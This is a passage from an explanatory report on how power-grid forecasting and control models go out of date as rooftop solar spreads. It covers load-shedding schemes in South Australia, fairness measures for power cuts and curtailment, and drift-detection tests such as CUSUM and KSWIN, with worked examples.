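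The load test in the same task did strain the network by lowering its voltages. With no control, voltages broke the limits in an average of 0.93 of the 48 half-hours in a day. A fixed rule that adjusts each device according to its local voltage reduced this average to 0.33, and the best learned controllers reduced it to 0.23, so a learned controller can do better than a fixed rule under some changed conditions. A learned controller trained with adjustable penalties, the approach that worked well on the transmission network, reduced the average only to 0.83.

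Pan and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

### Protection relays

Protection relays detect faults, such as a fallen line, and open circuit breakers to isolate them. Many trip when the current exceeds a fixed threshold. Engineers chose these thresholds for grids in which fault current came from one direction.

Suppose a relay at a substation trips above 600 amperes, and a fault at the far end of its circuit used to draw 700 amperes through it. Now that local generators supply part of the fault current, the substation supplies only 550 amperes and the relay does not trip. A relay that ignores the direction of current may also disconnect a healthy circuit, because generators on that circuit may send current back through the substation towards a fault on a neighbouring one.

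Researchers have proposed learned models as a replacement, which can use the whole pattern of current and voltage instead of a single threshold. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 studies, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and found high accuracy on simulated data but too little testing under real conditions. Switching from a threshold to a learned model may therefore replace an assumption that engineers can read with one hidden in the training data.

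### Load shedding when feeders export power

Under-frequency load shedding is the fast, automatic form of emergency load shedding. Relays usually disconnect whole feeders, the local circuits that run from a substation to a group of streets. The method is a fixed rule, but the choice of feeders relies on an assumption about the data, that each feeder draws power.

Take a feeder whose customers use 10 MW. Disconnecting it removes their demand from the grid, but also the output of their solar panels:

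| Rooftop solar output | Flow on the feeder | Effect of disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 10 MW in | Shortage shrinks by 10 MW |
| 6 MW | 4 MW in | Shortage shrinks by 4 MW |
| 10 MW | None | No change |
| 13 MW | 3 MW out | Shortage grows by 3 MW |

In the last case, customers using 10 MW lose power and frequency falls further. The next group of relays then disconnects more feeders, which may also be exporting.

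AEMO's *Minimum Operational Demand Thresholds in South Australia Review* describes South Australia as the first power system of its size, to AEMO's knowledge, to approach zero grid demand because of distributed resources. If the state's main link to the rest of the Australian grid fails while the state is importing power, load shedding is the main defence against a statewide blackout, according to ESIG's *Distributed PV Integration*. Over about a decade, the state separated from the rest of the grid roughly once every two years, in events that planners class as too unlikely to guard against routinely.

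Consider a hypothetical region that imports 500 MW over one link and has 5,000 MW s of stored energy. By the frequency formula, its frequency would fall at 2.5 Hz per second when the link fails. It would drop from 50 to 49 Hz in 0.4 seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to respond.

In July 2020, AEMO studied the effect of rooftop solar on South Australia's under-frequency load shedding scheme. In October it updated the limits on imports over the Heywood interconnector, so that losing the link would be less likely to cause cascading failures. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* records that in May 2021 AEMO worked with the local network company, SA Power Networks, to introduce dynamic arming, which automatically disarms a relay when its feeder exports power and rearms it when the feeder draws power again.

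Dynamic arming avoids the harm of disconnecting exporting feeders but does not restore the lost load relief. Suppose 20 feeders draw 10 MW each at night, so that disconnecting them all relieves the grid of 200 MW. At noon, 12 of them draw 4 MW each and the other eight export 3 MW each, so disconnecting all 20 gives only 48 − 24 = 24 MW of relief. Dynamic arming leaves the exporting feeders connected and doubles the relief to 48 MW, which is still less than a quarter of the night-time figure. ESIG therefore lists dynamic arming alongside limiting imports and adding new loads to the scheme.

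The relay also needs a recent measurement. The South Australian Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021) requires relays to measure the direction of flow at least once every five minutes. A feeder that draws 1 MW under a passing cloud could be exporting a minute later, but a relay that measures only every five minutes might still be armed.

AEMO's *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023) returned to the problem, again because growing rooftop solar was making load shedding less effective. AEMO identified further measures and decided that it did not need to request special "protected event" status for separation under the national electricity rules. In May 2024 it completed an assessment of how much emergency response the state needs. These studies and equipment changes show that AEMO took the problem seriously, but not how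 well the armed relays would perform in a real separation.

AEMO has also reported on how rooftop solar affects load shedding in Victoria, Queensland and New South Wales. In a 2023 report with case studies from Victoria, it explored applying dynamic arming on regional lines at 66 kilovolts, on local lines at 22 kilovolts, or at individual customers' smart meters. The choice matters because some customers on an exporting feeder still draw power. Suppose that, on the feeder exporting 3 MW, homes without panels use 4 MW, while homes with panels use 6 MW and generate 13 MW. Disconnecting the feeder makes the shortage 3 MW worse, and disarming it leaves the shortage unchanged. Disconnecting only the homes without panels reduces the shortage by 4 MW, but then only those households would lose power.

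## Who bears the cost when the models are wrong?

When a model is out of date, the customers it harms may not be the ones whose data made it inaccurate. For example, new solar panels in one district can cause a neighbouring district without panels to lose power more often in emergencies. Researchers have found unequal outcomes in power cuts, solar connections and other grid decisions, with some evidence from real outages, meters and network maps. Most of these disparities have other causes, such as a house's position on its local network, and none of this research isolates distribution shift as the cause.

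### Where unequal outcomes come from

Some inequality comes from the wires and would remain even if the model were accurate and up to date. When rooftop panels export power, voltage rises along a feeder and tends to reach its upper limit first at the end furthest from the substation. De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, report that customers at that end get less room for new panels and are more likely to have their output curtailed.

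Gaps in the data are another source of error. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) reports that suppliers have often installed smart meters first where the work was cheap and convenient, and given hard-to-reach areas lower priority. Low-income households often lack smart meters, so the data miss their short peaks in demand during heat waves or extreme cold, according to Chen, Napolitano and colleagues (2024) in *Addressing machine learning bias to foster energy justice*. A model fitted to such data may serve these households badly even before the grid changes.

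Distribution shift can create a disparity that did not exist when engineers built the model or rule. Chen, Napolitano and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which planners still assume people work in offices. The planners' forecasts would misplace the peaks in demand, and rolling blackouts based on those forecasts could most affect areas with many remote workers.

A network company can replace a thin cable or install missing meters, but neither would correct a rule based on a pattern that no longer holds.

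### An example with two districts

In a hypothetical example, a grid operator has to disconnect one of two districts, A and B, in each emergency. The operator chooses the one with the higher measured load because that gives the most relief. Each district uses 10 MW, so the operator alternates between them. Over ten midday emergencies, each district loses power five times.

Residents of A then install rooftop panels that produce 6 MW at midday. A's measured load falls to 4 MW, so the rule selects B in all ten emergencies. At night, the two districts' measured loads are still equal.

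The rule is unchanged and the meters are accurate, but the rule uses measured load as a guide to how much each district consumes, and the panels have made that guide unreliable. Refitting a forecasting model would not restore equal treatment, because a correct forecast gives B every cut. An old forecast of 10 MW for each district would keep them taking turns, but disconnecting A would relieve the grid of only 4 MW when the operator expected 10 MW.

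District B may also be the poorer of the two. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) gives wealthy households as an example of early solar adopters. If so, B's residents would lose power more often because of an investment they could not afford to make themselves.

South Australia's dynamic arming, described in the previous section, has a similar tendency. It leaves feeders connected while they export power, so midday cuts fall on feeders with less solar. This conclusion comes from the scheme's design, not from data on who has lost power.

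### Three measures of fairness

One measure is equal error across groups. For a group m with Nₘ forecasts, the average error is

Eₘ = (1/Nₘ) Σ |Fᵢ − Aᵢ|,

where Fᵢ is a forecast and Aᵢ the actual value. A model meets this standard if Eₘ is the same for every group. It is a form of group fairness, which *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) distinguishes from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Equal error is a poor guide to who loses power. In the two-district example, the old forecast is 6 MW too high for A and exactly right for B, while the correct forecast has no error for either district and leaves B with all the cuts.

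Another measure compares the share of load that each group loses:

sₘ = load cut from group m / load that group m wanted.

*Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) limits the gap between the shares that any two places lose by requiring |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ δ. If δ is zero, every place must lose the same share.

A planner can instead protect the worst-off group by choosing the plan that makes the largest sₘ as small as possible. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, call this min-max fairness. It differs from equal shares when one place must lose a lot whatever the operator does. If a broken line forces one town to lose half its load, equal shares would mean cutting half the load everywhere without helping the town, whereas min-max fairness lets the other places keep their power.

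Fairness can reduce the total load served. De Carvalho and colleagues give a standard formula for this loss, the price of fairness:

(U − F) / U,

where U is the result of the most efficient plan and F the result of the fairer one.

Suppose the two districts face a midday shortage of 10 MW, and the operator can disconnect them street by street, with the same mix of homes and panels in every street. Disconnecting a share s of both districts gives 4s + 10s = 14s of relief, so s must be 10/14, or about 71%:

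| Plan | Share of A disconnected | Share of B disconnected | Measured load cut | Consumption lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect B | 0% | 100% | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Equal shares | 71% | 71% | 10 MW | 14.3 MW |

Equal shares leave customers with 5.7 MW of their consumption instead of 10 MW, so the price of fairness is 43%. Customers lose the extra 4.3 MW because disconnecting A's homes also disconnects their solar panels. An operator who looked only at measured load would miss this loss, because both plans cut measured load by 10 MW.

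### Good averages and poor local forecasts

*Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) reports that forecasts are more accurate for large groups of customers than for small ones. Independent errors largely cancel out when the forecasts are added together. If the forecasts for 10,000 similar households are each typically wrong by 50%, and the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by only 0.5%.

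Errors caused by new solar panels all have the same sign on a sunny day, so they do not cancel in this way. But they can still be hard to see in the total for a large system if the panels are concentrated in a few places. The 6 MW error in district A is 60% of what the district consumes but only 0.03% of a system load of 20,000 MW. An operator who checks only the system total would not notice it, even though the choice of which district to disconnect depends on the local figure.

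Real meter data show that forecast errors can differ between social groups even without a change in solar capacity. Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, tested nine learned models on London households, using data from 2013 and early 2014. A commercial classification placed each household in a social group. When the models forecast a week of consumption from the previous four days, their mean squared errors were:

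| Group | Lowest error of the nine models | Highest error of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Comfortable | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Adversity | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| Challenged | 0.134 | 0.192 |

The affluent group had about twice the forecast error of the adversity group, so poorer households do not always get worse forecasts. Part of the difference may be because affluent households used more electricity, and larger loads tend to produce larger squared errors. The figures for the challenged group come from only seven households and are too uncertain to rank the models. In the other three groups the choice of model made little difference, so switching models would not have closed the gap.

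Distribution shift from solar did not cause these differences. The London test did not examine solar growth, and for a second test on 73 American homes, Kavoosighafi and colleagues left solar generation out of the load they calculated, so the models forecast only consumption.

### Power cuts

The most direct evidence of unequal power cuts comes from Winter Storm Uri, which caused widespread outages in Texas in 2021. Pollack and colleagues cite research by Shah and others, who found that minority groups lost disproportionately more power at every income level and that income had less influence. These disparities were measured on a working grid, but as Pollack and colleagues describe it, the research does not link the outages to solar growth or an out-of-date model.

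Research on fairer load shedding relies mainly on simulation. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) measures inequality between nodes with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when every node is equally affected. When the optimisation left out this measure, the risk to particular nodes rose steeply after a generator was lost. Including it spread the cuts more evenly but could slightly increase the total load shed.

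Zhou and colleagues used machine learning to make fair load shedding fast enough for an emergency. Their test network has 73 nodes and represents part of the south-western United States. The optimisation limits differences in power cuts between places and discourages cuts that correlate with local rates of disability, minority status and three other social characteristics. A neural network predicts which constraints will bind, and the program then solves a set of linear equations in 0.3 milliseconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the full optimisation.

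For limits that bind in some cases and not in others, the neural network correctly predicted whether they would bind 99.46% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to patterns with too few training examples. Distribution shift could therefore lead to unfairness, because some of those limits are the fairness limits. In the training cases, load increased at two nodes and never fell below its starting level. If rooftop solar reduced load below that level, the network might wrongly predict that a fairness limit does not bind, and the equations would then ignore that limit. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a case.

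Direct research on the subject is scarce. *AI Bias in Power Systems Domain* (2025) searched four academic databases for work on AI bias in power systems, found little, and added general research on bias to fill the gap. It warns that a forecasting model trained mostly on urban data may under-forecast rural load, but this example is hypothetical. To show that distribution shift had made power cuts less equal, researchers would need records of which feeders an operator disconnected before and after solar spread, and the underlying demand on each. The Uri findings and the simulations do not make this comparison.

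### Solar curtailment

Curtailment can be unequal because reducing output at some houses lowers voltage more than reducing it at others. An optimiser that minimises total losses will keep curtailing the houses where this has the larger effect. In the simulations in *The Added Value of Coordinating Inverter Control* (2020), central control raised curtailment by up to 20% for some customers, compared with letting each inverter act alone, while other customers had no curtailment.

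A household's consumption, as well as its position on the network, can affect how much of its solar output is curtailed. *Reducing the Unfairness of Coordinated Inverter Dispatch in PV-Rich Distribution Networks* (2020) links higher curtailment at three simulated households to their lower loads, since a home that uses less of its own solar power has more to export. Giving fairness more weight in the optimisation made curtailment more even but significantly increased line losses. Total curtailment was still lower than when inverters responded only to local voltage. *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* (2022) likewise finds, for 50 simulated customers, that penalising unfairness moves curtailment away from the most efficient pattern.

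What counts as equal curtailment is open to dispute. Suppose one house produces 4 kW, another produces 8 kW, and the network company must cut 3 kW. Cutting equal amounts would take 1.5 kW from each, which is 37.5% of the smaller system's output but less than 19% of the larger one's. Cutting in proportion to output would take 25% from each, or 1 kW from the smaller system and 2 kW from the larger.

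Decentralisation creates the need for curtailment, but in these simulations the network's physics and the optimiser's objective make it unequal. The disparity would appear even if all the data were correct, so distribution shift is not its cause.

### Limits on new connections

Before a household connects solar panels, the network company may check the hosting capacity, which is how much generation the local circuit can take without an upgrade. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* points out that timing matters as well as location, because early adopters can use up the capacity that later applicants need.

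The result depends on how the network company defines the best allocation. Take two houses on one feeder, and suppose that each kilowatt of solar at the far house raises voltage twice as much as a kilowatt at the near one. If c₁ is the near house's capacity and c₂ the far house's, the voltage limit might be

c₁ + 2c₂ ≤ 12.

| Goal | Near house | Far house | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
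| Largest total capacity | 12 kW | 0 kW | 12 kW | 0% |
| Largest value of log c₁ + log c₂ | 6 kW | 3 kW | 9 kW | 25% |
| Equal capacity | 4 kW | 4 kW | 8 kW | 33% |

*Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment* (2025) compares linear and logarithmic goals for allocating capacity on a simulated 36-node feeder, and finds that the choice of goal can make the allocation inequitable. Under the logarithmic goal, every house gets some capacity, because the logarithm falls without limit as capacity approaches zero.

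Hosting-capacity maps from California's two largest utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, show how tight these limits are on real networks. In figures available by 2021, 57% of Pacific Gas & Electric's households and 59% of Edison's lacked the grid capacity for 4.5 kW of solar each, enough to match an average household's annual consumption. These percentages apply if power is not allowed to flow back beyond the substation. Without that restriction, they fall to 31% and 25%.

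Both sets of figures include capacity that existing panels already use. When reverse flow is restricted and only the remaining capacity is counted, the share of households without access rises to about 77% and 70%. Hosting capacity per household was also lower in areas with larger Black populations and in areas that the state classes as disadvantaged.

The Californian figures are calculated limits, not counts of refused applications, and the utilities had so far let small systems connect without a detailed study. The correlation with race does not show its cause, and there is no evidence that an out-of-date model caused it. Projections of vehicle charging in California to 2035 are less one-sided. A higher share of feeders in disadvantaged communities would need upgrades, but the upgrades would be smaller on average, and costs would be roughly in proportion to benefits.

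### Investment to prevent power cuts

Pollack and colleagues simulated a transmission network that resembles the Texas grid over five days of high wildfire risk. To avoid starting fires, the operator switched off risky power lines, which left some customers without power. The team then compared ways to spend $1 billion on burying lines. Some plans followed Justice40, a US federal policy under the Biden administration that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain investments to disadvantaged communities. The team used a federal index to identify these areas:

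| Plan | Load lost, all customers | Load lost, Indigenous residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% | 2.1 |
| Smallest total loss | 0.33% | 0.97% | 2.9 |
| 40% of budget to disadvantaged areas | 0.35% | 1.07% | 3.1 |
| 40% of the reduction in losses to disadvantaged areas | 0.45% | 1.41% | 3.1 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 0.49% | 0.75% | 1.5 |

Minimising the total loss helped Indigenous residents in absolute terms but increased their disadvantage relative to everyone else. Reserving 40% of the benefits for disadvantaged areas left Indigenous residents with larger losses than the plan that ignored equity did. With a different index, one of the two 40% rules reduced their losses slightly, to 0.88%.

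Pollack and colleagues attribute this failure largely to averaging. Indigenous people make up less than 1% of the Texas population and are a small minority even where they are most concentrated. An index for a whole area therefore mostly reflects their neighbours. The min-max plan avoids the problem by calculating each group's losses directly, although it assumes that every group at a node loses the same share of its load.

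*Resilience-Oriented DG Siting and Sizing Considering Energy Equity Constraint* (2024) reports a more favourable result on a 33-node network. A stricter equity limit led planners to place local generators in low-income communities, which reduced expected power cuts there. Cuts rose elsewhere but stayed fairly low. Neither simulation involves distribution shift, since the disparities come from where people live, what protection costs and which goal the planner chooses.

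### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a group of home batteries, electric vehicles and flexible appliances that a company, called an aggregator, operates together. The aggregator pays households for the energy they supply or save, then sells it to the market. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that prices set only for profit favour customers who can respond more. In data from iFlex, a field experiment in Norway, those customers tended to have higher incomes.

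The team used the Norwegian data to simulate three fairness rules separately, with the aggregator collecting energy equal to 80% of customers' normal demand. A customer's net benefit is the payment received minus the cost or discomfort of supplying the energy:

| Rule | Change in customers' total net benefit | Change in aggregator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal energy supplied | +11.91% | −0.69% |
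| Equal prices | +29.42% | −2.32% |
| Equal net benefit | +50.47% | −6.45% |

A higher total can leave some customers no better off. In the team's model with two types of customer, equal prices never helped the less flexible type and could exclude them. Equal net benefit protected them but gave the more flexible type no gain. Enforcing all three rules at once reduced the aggregator's profit to zero.

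These disparities come from differences between customers, not from distribution shift. Chen, Kim and colleagues assume that the aggregator knows exactly how each customer will respond, so their analysis doesn't cover the case where the aggregator's model is wrong.

### Equal treatment, load served and cost

The argument for serving as much load as possible is that any other plan leaves more demand unmet. In the two-district example, equal shares leave an extra 4.3 MW unmet. Zhou and colleagues also warn that requiring exactly equal cuts is often uneconomical and may be impossible alongside other limits.

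Supporters of equal treatment can reply that the most efficient plan may cut off the same people every time. Ten cuts for one district are probably worse than five for each of two, because food spoils and batteries run down, yet the total in megawatts can be the same. Fairness can also have little effect on the total load served. In the Texas simulation, protecting the worst-off group increased the load lost by about half, from 0.33% to 0.49%, but reduced the load served by only 0.16%. The effect of the same plan can therefore look large or small depending on which figure is used.

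Outages that are shared equally can still harm some customers more than others. *Data Ethics and Bias* (2022), guidance from the British research organisation Energy Systems Catapult, notes that losing power can harm people who depend on dialysis machines. This is a reason to give some customers priority, but the Texas results show that a priority rule based on area averages can miss the people it is meant to protect.

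A fairer plan also has drawbacks. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, regulators decide what price of fairness is acceptable, and local network companies usually bear it through higher operating costs or less renewable generation. Customers in favourable positions on the network are also worse off when they give up some output so that others can export more.

In the two-district example, A's residents would lose power that they could otherwise have kept. They could object that the shortage would be 16 MW instead of 10 MW without the 6 MW their panels already supply during the emergency. B's residents could answer that they still lose power every time, and that some of them rent their homes or have no room left on their feeder for their own panels.

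## How can an operator tell that a model has gone out of date?

An operator can check a model's inputs, its residuals and records of the physical grid for signs that the model is out of date. For a load forecast, residuals are the most direct evidence, but ordinary weather errors can hide a small bias for weeks. Statistical tests find such a bias by adding up errors that keep the same sign, or by comparing recent errors with older ones. Most published comparisons of these tests use data from buildings or public benchmarks, not system operators' live forecasts.

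### Inputs, residuals and physical records

Input monitoring compares a model's current inputs with those in its training data, so it can give a warning before anyone knows the outcome. If tomorrow's forecast temperature is 41 degrees and the highest in the training data is 38, the operator knows today that the load forecast is an extrapolation.

Input monitoring misses the growth of rooftop solar if the model's only inputs are weather and calendar. In the invented system from earlier sections, doubling solar capacity lowers average midday load by 2,000 MW but leaves temperature, sunshine and the days of the week unchanged, so no test on those inputs could detect the change. The panels' output is not available as an extra input because of privacy and divided responsibility, as *Environment-Dependent Components Identification of Behind-the-Meter Resources via Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes.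 If the model also takes recent load as an input, monitoring can partly detect solar growth, because that growth changes recent load.

Residual monitoring compares forecasts with what happened. It can detect any change that makes the forecasts worse, including one that does not affect the inputs, but it does not identify the cause and works only once the outcome is known. For some models, the operator has to create the residuals. It can check a learned dispatch model by running a conventional solver on a sample of the same cases, and a stability classifier by simulating a sample of faults.

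Operators can use records of installed equipment to detect a change before many forecasts have gone wrong. Suppose the solar register shows 300 MW of new panels since the operator fitted the model, and average midday output is 0.5 MW per megawatt of capacity. The operator should then expect the model to over-forecast midday demand net of solar by an average of 150 MW. This works only if the register is up to date.

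A register also contains no information about clouds. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added registry data to a forecasting model for Californian utilities. This reduced errors for Pacific Gas & Electric but slightly increased them for Southern California Edison. The result fits the explanation that capacity figures change too slowly to capture fast changes in cloud. Registrations are therefore more useful for detecting that a model is ageing than for predicting the size of its errors the next day.

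Reverse flow at a substation shows that local generation exceeds local demand, which is why dynamic arming of load-shedding relays relies on it. But a feeder whose panels supply 90% of midday demand exports nothing, so the absence of reverse flow does not mean that local generation is low.

Switching and outage logs help to explain sudden jumps in error, such as the equal and opposite errors at two substations after customers are transferred from one to the other. *Ensuring cybersecurity of smart grid against data integrity attacks* describes a related problem in software that detects falsified grid measurements. An abrupt physical change, such as a line outage, makes this software misclassify new data, so the study analyses how real changes in the grid differ from manipulated readings.

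### The cumulative-sum test

A single over-forecast of 150 MW is weak evidence of a bias, because an ordinary error in the sunshine forecast can be larger. The same over-forecast every day for a week is much stronger evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k),

where e(t) is the residual on day t and S starts at zero. The operator subtracts an allowance k each day so that small errors do not build up. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long run of under-forecasts from hiding a later over-forecast. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

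Suppose k = 50 MW, h = 500 MW, there is one midday residual a day, and weather causes no errors. The operator starts using a model it fitted before customers installed the 300 MW of new panels. The model over-forecasts by an average of 150 MW from the first day, so S rises by 100 MW a day.

Now suppose instead that the model is accurate at the start and customers install 4 MW of panels a day, so that the bias grows by 2 MW a day. For 25 days the bias does not exceed k, and S stays at zero. After that, S rises by 2 MW, then 4 MW, then 6 MW, and reaches n(n + 1) after n more days:

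| Day | Residual, sudden bias | S, sudden bias | Residual, growing bias | S, growing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 MW | 100 MW | 2 MW | 0 |
| 5 | 150 MW | 500 MW | 10 MW | 0 |
| 6 | 150 MW | 600 MW (alarm) | 12 MW | 0 |
| 25 | | | 50 MW | 0 |
| 46 | | | 92 MW | 462 MW |
| 47 | | | 94 MW | 506 MW (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on day 6 for the sudden bias and on day 47 for the growing bias, which has reached 94 MW by then. Customers have installed 188 MW of new panels by day 47, so an up-to-date register would have given an earlier warning.

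There is a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Doubling h to 1,000 MW delays the first alarm from day 6 to day 11. With h at 500 MW, one badly forecast day with a residual of 600 MW adds 550 MW to S and triggers the alarm by itself. An operator would therefore choose k and h based on how much the residuals varied while the model still fitted well.

As written, the test detects only over-forecasts. To detect under-forecasts, the operator can also run it on −e(t). ISO New England's target for the share of errors in one direction is a simpler check for the same problem, but it ignores the size of the errors.

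### Page-Hinkley, ADWIN and KSWIN

Machine-learning researchers call tests of this kind drift detectors. The Page-Hinkley test also adds up deviations, but it measures each one from the average of all values so far instead of from zero. It raises an alarm when the total has risen more than h above its lowest point. It therefore detects changes in the errors, but not a constant bias of 150 MW that was present from the test's first day. If the test starts when the bias starts to grow, the average grows too, and with the same settings the alarm comes later, on day 83, when the bias is 166 MW. A long earlier record of accurate forecasts would keep the average near zero and bring the alarm closer to day 47.

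ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of past values that grows until it detects a change. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The threshold is higher when the values vary a lot and lower when both parts are long.

KSWIN compares whole distributions instead of averages. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, applied it to daily errors, comparing the latest 30 days with 30 days drawn at random from earlier in a 100-day window. The test finds the largest gap d between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if

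d > √(−ln α / r),

where r is the number of days in each sample and α sets the sensitivity. With r = 30 and α = 0.005, the threshold is 0.42. If 80% of the older days had errors below 300 MW, KSWIN would raise an alarm once fewer than 38% of the recent days did.

An operator that runs KSWIN on signed residuals can detect errors that grow in both directions while their average stays at zero. CUSUM can miss this pattern, which occurs when solar capacity doubles and the operator refits a model that has no sunshine input. Derzsi and colleagues used absolute errors, which show that forecasts have become worse but not whether they are too high or too low.

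### Splitting the residuals

Suppose new rooftop solar makes midday forecasts 300 MW too high, and new vehicle charging makes evening forecasts 300 MW too low for the same number of hours. The errors cancel, so the daily average forecast error is zero and a test on that average never raises an alarm. Separate CUSUM (cumulative sum) tests for midday over-forecasts and evening under-forecasts both raise an alarm on day 3.

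A small experiment in *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) shows that forecast error can depend strongly on the hour. It used hourly household data from Houston, with artificial solar profiles added in some cases. A neural network that received only past net load made large errors around midday. A second network also received past solar output and a simple solar forecast, and its midday errors were much smaller. The two were about equally accurate at night, so an average over all 24 hours would have understated the midday difference.

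Grouping days by sky condition can also speed up detection. In the invented system, each megawatt of panels produces 0.75 MW at midday on a clear day and 0.125 MW on a cloudy one. If the model has a sunshine input but its capacity figure is 300 MW too low, it over-forecasts by 225 MW on clear days and by 37.5 MW on cloudy days. A test that uses only clear days adds 175 MW on each of them and raises an alarm on the third, which comes by day 5 if three of the first five days are clear. A test that uses only cloudy days never raises an alarm, because the 37.5 MW error is smaller than k. An alarm that occurs only on clear middays also points to solar as the cause, since a new data centre would cause under-forecasts in every group.

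The operator also has to split residuals by area and scale k and h to each one, because a test with an allowance of 50 MW would never trigger on the 6 MW forecast error in the previous section's district A.

Each split adds tests, and more tests produce more false alarms. With 24 hours, two sky conditions and eight areas, an operator would run 384 tests. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month, the control room would receive nearly four a month. Grouping the hours into night, morning, midday and evening reduces this to 64 tests and fewer than one false alarm a month.

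### Seasons, holidays and late meter data

A detector can mistake a normal season for a lasting change. For example, the detector KSWIN, with a 100-day window, compares April with the preceding winter and early spring. Derzsi and colleagues classify seasonal variation in heating and ventilation equipment as recurring drift. In district heating, *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) describes similar conditions returning each year as the balance shifts between space heating and hot water.

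Comparing this April's residuals with those of earlier Aprils removes much of the seasonal effect but keeps the effect of new solar panels, which is the change the operator wants to find.

Holidays cause large errors on single days. An operator can leave holidays out of the test or cap each residual. With a cap of 250 MW, one day can add at most 200 MW to S, so it takes at least three bad days to trigger an alarm. The cap would not delay either alarm in the table above, because the residuals there never exceed 150 MW.

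Researchers can rarely measure the false-alarm rate on real data. Bayram and colleagues point out that usually nobody knows when the true changes occurred, so studies judge a detector by forecast accuracy after retraining and by the resources that retraining uses.

Late meter readings delay every test that uses residuals. If readings arrive 14 days after the event, the alarm for the sudden bias comes on day 20 instead of day 6. The alarm for the growing bias comes on day 61, when the bias has reached 122 MW.

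Incomplete readings can also cause a false alarm. If 1% of an 18,000 MW load is missing from the record, an accurate forecast appears 180 MW too high, and the CUSUM test raises an alarm after four days. The operator needs to check that the readings are complete before concluding that the model is wrong.

### Studies of transmission grids

Two studies from 2025 deal with drift on transmission grids, but neither tests a system operator's load forecast. In *Handling concept drift in data-oriented power grid operations*, Miyata and Ishikawa (2025) studied software that clusters grid measurements to recognise the grid's state. They simulated power oscillations on the standard WECC179 model and made the patterns change abruptly, incrementally or gradually.

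Re-DBSCAN, a clustering method, detects drift in the measurements and updates its clusters as it runs. Its clusters lost less purity than those of methods without a drift detector, meaning that they mixed fewer measurements from different states. This supports updating the clusters, but does not show whether a fixed update schedule would have worked as well.

In *Data Drift Detection and Assessment for AI-hybrid Models*, Adjed, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2025) examined transmission systems using physics-informed neural networks, which include physical equations in their training. They tracked covariate shift, concept shift and label shift (a change in how often each outcome occurs). They note that several types usually contribute to a detected change at once, and their experiments traced how each one's contribution changed over time.

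### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Operators can retrain models on a schedule without first detecting that they are out of date. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month on load data from TransnetBW, a German transmission operator, to allow for possible concept shift. Each new model uses the latest month for validation and everything before it for training. The newest training data are therefore a month old when the model enters use and two months old when the next one replaces it.

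One direct comparison of schedules and alarms includes a building that gained solar panels. Mariano-Hernández, Hernández-Callejo and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Integration of Drift Detection Methods in Learning Algorithms*, forecast the hourly consumption of two buildings at the University of Valladolid in Spain. They trained models on data from 2016 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. For the building with solar panels, the average percentage errors were:

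| Model | No retraining | ADWIN alarms (15 retrainings) | KSWIN alarms (108 retrainings) | Daily (365 retrainings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 19.47% | 17.61% | 16.44% | 16.14% |
| Gradient boosting | 17.78% | 16.96% | 16.68% | 16.55% |
| Convolutional network | 16.97% | 21.49% | 19.67% | 18.89% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 17.58% | 19.18% | 17.38% | 18.09% |

For the random forest, which averages many decision trees, KSWIN achieved 91% of the improvement from daily retraining with 30% as many retrainings. ADWIN achieved 56% of the improvement with 4% as many. The neural networks mostly became less accurate when retrained. Mariano-Hernández and colleagues attribute this to the small amounts of new data, but they also retrained the two kinds of model differently, rebuilding the trees from scratch and updating only the last two layers of the networks. The building had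 efficiency improvements as well as new solar panels, so the results do not isolate the effect of the panels.

Scheduled updating has a larger advantage over alarm-triggered updating in household data. Bayram and colleagues forecast the consumption of nine Swedish homes an hour ahead. Daily updating reduced percentage error by an average of 40.9% compared with a model they never updated. Alarm-triggered updating reduced it by 8.6%, 16.3% or 25.0%, depending on the detector's sensitivity.

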